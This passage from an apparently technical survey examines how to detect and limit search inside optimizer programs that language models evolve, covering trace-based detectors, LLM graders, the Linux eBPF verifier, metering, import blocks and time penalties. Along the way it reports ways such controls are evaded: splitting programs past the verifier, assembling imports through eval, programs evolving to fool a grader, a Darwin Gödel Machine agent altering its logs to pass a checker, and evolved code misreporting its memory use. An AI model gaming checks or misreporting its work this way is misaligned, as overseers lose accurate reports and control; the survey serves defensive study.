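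Every test classifies a precomputed table as a program without search, which is correct at run time. The tests cannot show whether the table came from an earlier search, a formula or a language model's memory.

Other cases depend on what counts as a candidate. In a program for the travelling salesman problem, the nearest-neighbour rule always goes to the closest unvisited point. It compares many possible next points but builds only one tour, so it counts as a search if the candidates are points and as a constructor if they are tours. The EvoTrace contest program that chose a graph size by estimated score ran a real search with an explicit objective, but it compared at most 100 combinations of strategy and size, so its choice carried less than seven bits of information. For such programs, the number of candidates is more informative than a yes or no answer to whether they search.

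### Features and traces of generated optimizers

Researchers have built several tools for analysing optimizers that language models write, though mainly to explain differences in performance or to keep a population of programs diverse.

van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, measure features of the code itself. These include its number of tokens, the number of independent paths through it, and the size and depth of its syntax tree, which represents how its parts nest. They plot how the features change from parent to child, and found that programs tend to become more complex with repeated prompting, sometimes at the expense of performance.

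Such features describe a program's size and shape, which reveal little about search. `pack` has one loop and two `if` statements, which makes four independent paths. A function that uses three `if` statements to turn an exam mark into a grade also has four. *LLaMEA-SAGE* (2026) uses such features to steer evolution, by prompting the language model to increase or decrease a chosen feature. A detector based on these features would probably be easy to fool, since a language model can lengthen or shorten a program without changing how it searches.

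In *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Zhang and Lu (2026) took a nearest-neighbour program for the travelling salesman problem and replaced `argmin` with `argmax`, so that it always goes to the farthest point. The two programs behave in opposite ways, but similarity measures based on syntax trees and data flow rate them as identical.

Their alternative, BehaveSim, records the sequence of partial or complete solutions that each program produces. For sequences $X$ and $Y$, the similarity is

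$$1 - \frac{\text{DTW}(X, Y)}{\min(|X|, |Y|)}.$$

DTW, or dynamic time warping, is the smallest total distance between the sequences when their entries are matched in order and an entry may be used more than once. The sequences 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, 0, 0.5, 1 have a distance of zero and a similarity of 1, because the second only pauses at the start. Zhang and Lu tested the measure on four kinds of program pairs and report these average similarities:

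| Pair of programs | Syntax tree | Final results | BehaveSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar code, different steps, same results | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Similar code, different steps and results | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Different code, same steps and results | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Different code and steps, same results | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

BehaveSim correctly gives its highest value to pairs of programs that take the same steps, but the 0.73 it gives to programs that behave differently is still high. Recording every variable worked worse than recording only the solutions, because the extra detail hid the differences that mattered.

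The recorded sequences could help detect search. `pack` produces one complete layout after another, while a constructor usually adds pieces to a single solution. But a sequence does not show why a program moved from one solution to the next. A sorting algorithm, for example, produces a series of complete lists without using a score to choose between them. BehaveSim also covers only programs that build or improve their answers step by step.

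van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery*, come closer to a test for search, because they log the score of every point as well as its position. They evolved optimizers on ten functions of five variables, with 10,000 evaluations per run, and calculated about a dozen measures from the logs. One is the share of steps that improve on the best result so far. Another, the exploration percentage, compares the distances between successive points with those between random points. In their setup random points are about 9.1 apart on average, so a batch of points about 0.9 apart counts as 10 percent exploration. The better optimizers explored less and concentrated on promising regions.

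These logs could distinguish guided search from blind sampling. If a program picks points at random, the $n$th point is the best so far with probability $1/n$, so 10,000 points should produce about ten improvements. Many more would suggest that earlier scores guide later choices. A fixed sequence of points that happens to approach the optimum could produce the same pattern, but that sequence would stay the same on a different function. This approach works here because the benchmark supplies the functions and can record every call. Evolved programs that score candidates in their own code would need extra instrumentation.

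### Classification by language models

A language model can read the whole program and combine all of these signs, but there is little evidence on how accurately it identifies search. For *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Gemini 3 summarized the evolved Ramsey programs and sorted them into four families by whether they start from random, algebraic, cyclic or mixed constructions. The researchers checked the summaries but give no error rate. The families overlap ($R(3,6)$ appears in three), and they describe a search's starting point rather than whether a program searches at all. However, the researchers left out the two programs that only returned memorized graphs.

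Pelleriti and colleagues did measure accuracy, but for types of edit. When they checked the language model's labels against a researcher's, the average kappa over the nine types was 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.77 means that the labels agree in 88.5 percent of cases. This is substantial agreement, but the sample came from only three runs, and the researcher had also helped to define the types.

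The labels failed this check only for external dependencies, the type that would include most imported solvers. A short script can list a program's imports without a language model, which makes this failure less serious for detecting search. It is harder to determine whether an imported function performs a search and whether the program uses the result. Even perfect labels would not be enough to determine this, because adding a plotting library and adding an optimizer count as the same type of edit.

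Even an accurate classifier would produce many false alarms where search is rare. Suppose a classifier is right about 95 percent of programs that search and 95 percent of those that do not. In an archive of 1,000 programs, 50 of which search, it would correctly flag about 48 programs and wrongly flag about 48 of the other 950.

A developer could reduce these errors by asking the model for evidence as well as a verdict. For `pack`, the model should name `new` as the candidate, `score` as the objective, and lines 9 and 11 as the comparisons. The developer can then log the calls to `score` and disable both lines to see whether the result gets worse. This evidence is much easier to check than a proof that a program never stops, because a search that runs within the time limit leaves a finite record.

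## Restricting or removing search from evolved programs

A developer who does not want an evolved program to search can reject certain code before it runs, stop the program after a set amount of work, change how programs are scored, or deploy something simpler instead. Most of these methods limit things that searches need, such as loops, solvers and running time, rather than search itself, because there is no precise definition of search for a tool to apply. As a result, they also affect programs that do not search.

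### How the Linux eBPF verifier limits loops

eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for example to decide which process runs next. A faulty program there could crash the whole machine. A part of the kernel called the verifier therefore reads each program first and rejects it unless it can establish that the program is safe. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* describes the check, which works roughly like this:

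1. The verifier goes through the instructions in order and tracks the range of values that each register (a storage slot for one number) could hold.
2. At a branch, it splits the range and follows both paths. If a value lies between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it exceeds 20, one path continues with 10 to 20 and the other with 21 to 30.
3. On every path, it checks that the program touches only permitted memory and eventually stops.
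4. It counts every instruction it inspects, on all paths together, and gives up after one million.

Until version 5.3 of the Linux kernel, the eBPF verifier rejected all loops. It now accepts a loop if it can follow every iteration to the end, but the instructions in each iteration count towards its limit of one million. A loop of 20 instructions can therefore run at most 50,000 times, or fewer if it contains branches, so the verifier would reject an annealing loop of that length with 100,000 steps.

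Comparisons make searches especially slow to verify. Each time a program checks whether a new candidate is better, the verifier usually cannot determine the result and has to consider both outcomes. If it followed every combination separately, 20 comparisons would produce $2^{20}$ paths, about a million. The verifier can skip states equivalent to ones it has already checked, so it can often handle more comparisons than this count suggests.

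Larger searches can still pass the verifier in at least three ways. A program can have the kernel run a loop, and the verifier then checks the loop's body only once. ebpfchirp's *Loops and Iterators in eBPF* puts the maximum at about eight million rounds, enough for 23 bits of random sampling. A program can also hand over to a second program, which the verifier checks separately with a fresh count. Developers already split ordinary programs to stay within the limits, and *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) found this to be the most common workaround it examined, with 27 of 72 cases. Finally, an eBPF program can keep data between runs, so it could try one new setting each time the kernel calls it and store the best, without a loop in any single run.

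The verifier thus limits how much a program can search in one run, but does not check what the search is for. *Towards Agentic OS* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the verifier can miss a scheduler that treats processes unfairly or never lets some run. The paper's system adds a separate analysis for such faults and tests each scheduler in a small virtual machine.

Programs that pass the verifier run at full speed because the checks are already complete. The main drawback is that the verifier also rejects some safe programs. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, trace some of these rejections to the verifier exploring impossible branches. For example, it may have a record showing that a value is 15 and still explore the branch where the value is at most 10, which wastes part of its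 million-instruction limit. In one incident, a cluster of servers lost its network connections after a reboot because the verifier had rejected valid programs. The paper's remedy detects impossible branches early and adds 1.48 percent overhead on average.

### Kernel policies evolved under these limits

Language models can write useful programs that satisfy the verifier. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) presents PolicySmith, a system that wrote 100 functions for congestion control, which decides how much data a computer may send before it receives confirmation. The verifier accepted 63 at the first attempt and another 19 after the model saw the error messages. The most common faults were decimal arithmetic, which the kernel does not allow, and missing checks for division by zero. The ban on decimal arithmetic also affects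 search, since the usual annealing rule needs it and a kernel program would have to approximate it with whole numbers.

In *MorphSched*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) evolved complete schedulers for 120 combinations of machine and workload. On average, the schedulers improved the main performance measure by 26.5 percent over Linux's default scheduler. In a selection of runs, 12 of 69 rounds failed to compile or pass the verifier, while 33 produced a working scheduler that missed its performance target, so the verifier was a smaller obstacle than the target. But the language model also wrote part of each scheduler as an ordinary program outside the kernel, where a search could run without the eBPF limits.

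In *Polymorph*, Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues (2026) show why developers may want to do the optimization in a separate program. They used OpenEvolve to evolve rules for which file data Linux should keep in memory. The evolved rules contained many constants that suited the recording used to score them. On new data, rules that language models had developed offline gained at most 3 percent over Linux's default. The researchers then had an AI agent write one rule with adjustable parameters, which a separate program outside the kernel tuned during use. This gained 8.4 percent. It needs no language model at run time, and the rule inside the kernel can stay simple because the separate program does the optimization.

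*Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) introduces Anvil, a language stricter than eBPF. Anvil has no pointers, arrays, recursion or unbounded loops, and it keeps no data between calls. An evolved function in Anvil can only score one candidate or calculate one number, and trusted code written by people does the rest. One task was to run jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any moment. In a single region, the best Anvil program saved 1.7 times as much as the best program from an unrestricted search with the same budget. Across several regions, the best Anvil program saved about 7 percent less than the best unrestricted one.

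The interface around the language mattered more than the ban on loops. In a cache experiment, Dwivedula and colleagues let the evolved function choose only among eight items that a standard rule had already picked for removal. The best result cut cache misses by 0.05 to 7.76 percent, depending on the data, compared with 0.04 to 7.53 percent for the standard rule alone. Evolution without restrictions reached 13.66 percent, but its programs broke the simulator's rules. The best one reported 16 bytes of bookkeeping per item while using up to 40, which let it store more than the cache could hold. The researchers had to correct this by hand before measuring the improvement.

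Even Anvil permits search, because it has comparisons, arithmetic and loops with a fixed maximum number of iterations. A function could try 1,000 possible values, score each by a formula and return the best. The scheduling program for cloud machines contains a similar-looking loop that does not search. It goes through 18 past observations to find the longest stretch in which cheap machines were available, so it compares past events rather than possible actions. A filter that rejected every loop with a running maximum would have removed this useful statistic.

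### Metered execution

A meter counts a program's operations while it runs and stops it when its allotment is used up. On the blockchain platform Ethereum, each instruction uses a set amount of "gas", and if a program runs out, the platform undoes its changes. Metering can be used on code that a verifier would reject, because nobody has to predict how long the program will take. The counting slows the program down, but it makes the program stop at the same point on fast and slow machines, which a time limit cannot guarantee.

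Suppose a packing program may use 10 million operations, and scoring a layout takes 10,000. The program can then compare at most 1,000 layouts, and choosing the best of 1,000 random layouts provides about 10 bits of selection. Halving the operation limit removes only one bit. To get down to 3 bits, or eight layouts, the developer would have to cut the limit to 80,000 operations, which may also be too few for a long calculation that involves no search. The same limit restricts gradient descent less, because it needs fewer trials.

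The meter also has to count operations inside libraries. If a call to SLSQP counted as one operation, 600 steps of optimization would count the same as one addition. A cap on calls to a supplied routine, as in RadonBench, doesn't count candidates that a program scores with its own code. A developer can cover both cases by counting all operations, including those in libraries, and separately capping calls to the supplied routine.

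Metering a program's search is most useful when the limit is the same during evolution and in use. The program then cannot search longer in use and reach a candidate that exposes a flaw in its inner objective, such as a packing whose circles overlap by a millionth. New inputs can still expose such a flaw.

### Blocking imports and the network

Blocking imports stops a program from loading solvers that other people have written. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends putting imports outside the code that may evolve, so that the developer decides which libraries are available. It also tells users to check each program's syntax tree before running it and severely penalize any program that contains `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` or `setattr`. `eval` and `exec` run text as code, so a program could assemble an import statement from fragments that a simple filter would miss. `getattr`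 and `setattr` can reach or change parts of a permitted library by name.

These checks don't stop a program from using search code of its own. Without its linear-programming library, the packing program `pack` could still move one centre at a time, shrink any circles that overlap and keep the better layout. It would probably need many more trials to get equally close to the best packing. Blocking libraries may also make search harder to find, because 40 lines of custom optimization code are harder to spot than the name of a well-known solver.

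A network block stops a program from calling a remote language model or solver and from downloading code. It disables a scaffold that relies on a remote model but does not affect an annealing program, which needs no connection. Programs can still use a model or solver on the same machine. Users of Google's service run the evaluator themselves, so they have to set up the block. They also need it wherever they deploy the program, because code that failed to connect during evolution could otherwise succeed there.

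### Time limits and runtime penalties

A time limit removes search only if it is tight for the task. Google Cloud recommends stopping any program after 30 minutes or less and submitting a very low score for it. This protects the evaluator from endless loops, but 30 minutes is ample time for a circle-packing search. In the Vulcan cache experiments, programs had 100 seconds to process a million requests. Dwivedula and colleagues report that this limit pushed evolution towards simpler statistics, because programs that used slower ones were more likely to run out of time.

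A penalty charges for every second, so even a program well inside the limit gains by stopping earlier. Suppose a search improves its score by 0.01 each time its running time $t$ doubles, and the evaluator subtracts $\lambda$ points per second. The program's total is

$$S(t) = S_1 + 0.01\log_2 t - \lambda t,$$

where $S_1$ is its score after one second without the penalty. The total is highest at

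$$t^* = \frac{0.01}{\lambda \ln 2}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.001$, the best running time is 14.4 seconds. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it is 1.44 seconds, and the solution is worse by about 0.033. A penalty ten times as large therefore cuts the search to a tenth of its length but does not remove it. Search disappears only when a program without it has a higher total than the best program with a short search.

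Developers can also report speed as a separate score. AlphaEvolve maximizes every score, so Google Cloud tells users to submit running time as a negative number. With two scores, the system can choose parents from the *Pareto frontier*, the programs that no other program beats on one score without doing worse on the other. A slow search program that finds the best solutions always belongs to this frontier. Separate scores therefore keep both fast and slow programs for someone to choose from, while a single combined score discourages search more.

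Hubinger and colleagues call a time penalty a "double-edged sword" because it discourages inner search but favours cruder proxy objectives in programs that still search. They add that a program with a cruder objective may win only because the penalty rewards its speed.

A program that plans van routes could run into this problem. Suppose it takes 10 milliseconds to simulate one route accurately, but only 0.01 milliseconds to measure the straight-line distances between its stops. In one second, the program can compare 100 routes by simulation or 100,000 by distance. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, it can simulate 100,000 routes too. If comparing more routes than that brings little benefit, simulation should then give better results because it is more accurate. With a limit of one second, using distance may well give better results. The resulting program would work in some cities but plan poor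 routes in one with a river and few bridges, where stops that are close in a straight line can be far apart by road.

The developer can reduce this side effect by including such cities in the evaluation. The program could also search by distance and then simulate only its best 50 routes, which would take half a second. FM Logistic's warehouse program similarly combines a quick filter with a more exact simulation.

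### Criteria graded by a language model

AlphaEvolve can ask a language model to grade each program on properties that are hard to express in a scoring function. Novikov and colleagues give simplicity as an example, and explain that the grade can count as an additional score or be a reason to discard the program. A developer could use the same feature to ask the model whether a program runs its own search.

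Preferring simple code would be a poor substitute for asking that question, because it could favour search, as the compression argument implies. For example, ten lines of hill-climbing are simpler than a table of 1,000 packings.

Asking a language model grader directly whether a program searches has a different weakness, because selection can favor programs that the grader wrongly passes. Suppose the grader catches 95 percent of programs that search, and the outer search proposes 1,000 such programs. About 50 will pass. If they score higher than the programs without search, they become the most likely parents, and their descendants inherit whatever misled the grader. The grader can then miss a larger share of searching programs from one generation to the next, even though it has not changed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent that altered its log format got past a checker in much this way.

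Removing comments and renaming variables before grading would remove some misleading cues. Running the finalists under the controlled changes described for detecting search would provide evidence that does not depend on how the code reads. Both steps add work to evaluation, and every false alarm discards an acceptable program.

### A fixed search with an evolved score

Developers can also write the search themselves and evolve only its scoring function, as in FunSearch. An evolved search then has less to add, and the developers know which candidates the program can consider and how many. In Dwivedula and colleagues' example for Vulcan, trusted code samples 32 items in a cache and removes the one with the worst score. Choosing one of 32 items is a search of at most five bits.

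An evolved scoring function can do well under this restriction. Dwivedula and colleagues used PolicySmith to evolve eight functions that score the items in a cache, and a fixed queue removes the item with the lowest score. All eight matched or beat 14 established methods on the recording used to evolve them. One also beat all 14 on 48 percent of the recordings in its dataset.

Keeping search out of an evolved program requires a narrow interface. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolves two functions that manage the memory where a language model keeps data about earlier pieces of text. One function scores the pieces, and the other selects which to keep. The selection function must return exactly the permitted number of different, valid positions. This rule makes the output usable, but the function could still compare thousands of selections before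 returning one. A scoring function can also search, for example by trying out future moves before it gives a score, so a developer may also need to meter the program's computation or restrict the language it is written in.

### Constructors, tables and checked outputs

A closed-form constructor calculates its answer without comparing candidates. It suits tasks with a simple pattern. Hubinger and colleagues mention tic-tac-toe, where a few rules are enough for perfect play. On less regular tasks, its answers may be worse. The formula in program B packs 26 circles with a total radius of 2.541, about 3.6 percent below AlphaEvolve's 2.635. Generalizer mode can look for better formulas, but some of the programs it produces may also search.

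A precomputed table keeps the quality of a search without running one in use. The developer runs the search beforehand on every possible input, checks the answers and stores them. This works only while the inputs are few. Each circle needs two coordinates and a radius, or 24 bytes at 8 bytes per number. If users may ask for any number of circles from 1 to 1,000, an average entry takes about 12 kilobytes. With 1,000 seconds of search per entry on one processor, the table grows as follows:

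| What the user can choose | Entries | Storage | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of circles (1,000 values) | 1,000 | 12 megabytes | 12 days |
| Also the container's width (100 values) | 100,000 | 1.2 gigabytes | 3.2 years |
| Also a round obstacle (10,000 positions, 10 sizes) | 10 billion | 120 terabytes | 317,000 years |

A thousand processors could fill the second table in just over a day, but the third would take them 317 years. A table covering $d$ choices with $k$ values each has $k^d$ entries, so each further choice multiplies the work by $k$.

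Rounding keeps a table finite when an input can take any value, but the developer has to round in a safe direction. If a container's width falls between two entries, the program should use the packing for the narrower one, because the packing for the wider one may not fit. The obstacle's position is harder to round, because a packing that avoids the obstacle at one position may overlap it at another.

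A table of stored answers could not cover every possible list of orders at FM Logistic's warehouse. Even if 100 waiting orders were each for one item from a different storage location, the 17,700 locations would allow more than $10^{266}$ possible lists. The program could store answers for a few typical lists, but it would need a rule or a search for all the others.

When there is only one problem to solve, the developer can keep the program's output and discard the program, which loses no quality and leaves nothing that could search. For example, a graph on 60 vertices fits into 222 bytes at one bit per possible edge, and it proves the same bound on a Ramsey number without the program that found it. The safety of this option depends on an exact check of the output, because an answer that exploits a faulty evaluator is still wrong after the program is gone.

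### The case against a ban

The table's growth shows why some tasks need search at run time. The warehouse receives new orders all day, and no known formula gives the best grouping for every list. Under a ban, the company would have to use rules of thumb, which may be adequate but would give up part of the saving. The results from *Polymorph* are similar for a much simpler decision, since fixed rules gained far less than the rule that another program kept tuning.

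A ban on search in the evolved code may also just move the search elsewhere. If the program uses a table or a stored output instead, the search happens before deployment, which is an improvement because people can check every result. If the search moves into a library or a tuning program next to the evolved code, it still runs after deployment, and a reviewer who reads only the evolved code will not see it. A ban therefore has to cover the evolved code and everything that runs with it.

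Code without search is not necessarily easier to understand. PolicySmith's best-performing cache function gives an item 20 points for each time a program has used it. It then subtracts 1/300 of the item's age, 1/500 of its size, and 40 points if the item is not on a list of recent removals, before making several more adjustments. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but a reader can't tell from it why the deduction is 40 or what would happen with different data.

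A program could instead search by replaying the last hour's requests under 50 listed settings and picking the one with the fewest cache misses. A reader can see its objective and every setting it could choose, and the developer can test all 50 in advance and remove any harmful ones. The program's choice still depends on the last hour's data, which could lead to a poor choice if demand suddenly changed, whereas a fixed formula would not react at all. A formula as short as the one in Google's job scheduler would be even easier to review, but it would have to perform well enough.

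A bounded search with a readable objective seems safer than a complicated heuristic when it has few candidates or its output can be checked exactly. The case for search is much weaker when a scaffold compares commands or pieces of code, because nobody can list the candidates in advance and running one may do damage before any check. Blocking network access and the execution of generated code makes the most sense for such scaffolds, although it may also remove what makes them useful. The same blocks have almost no downside for a circle-packing program and leave its search intact.
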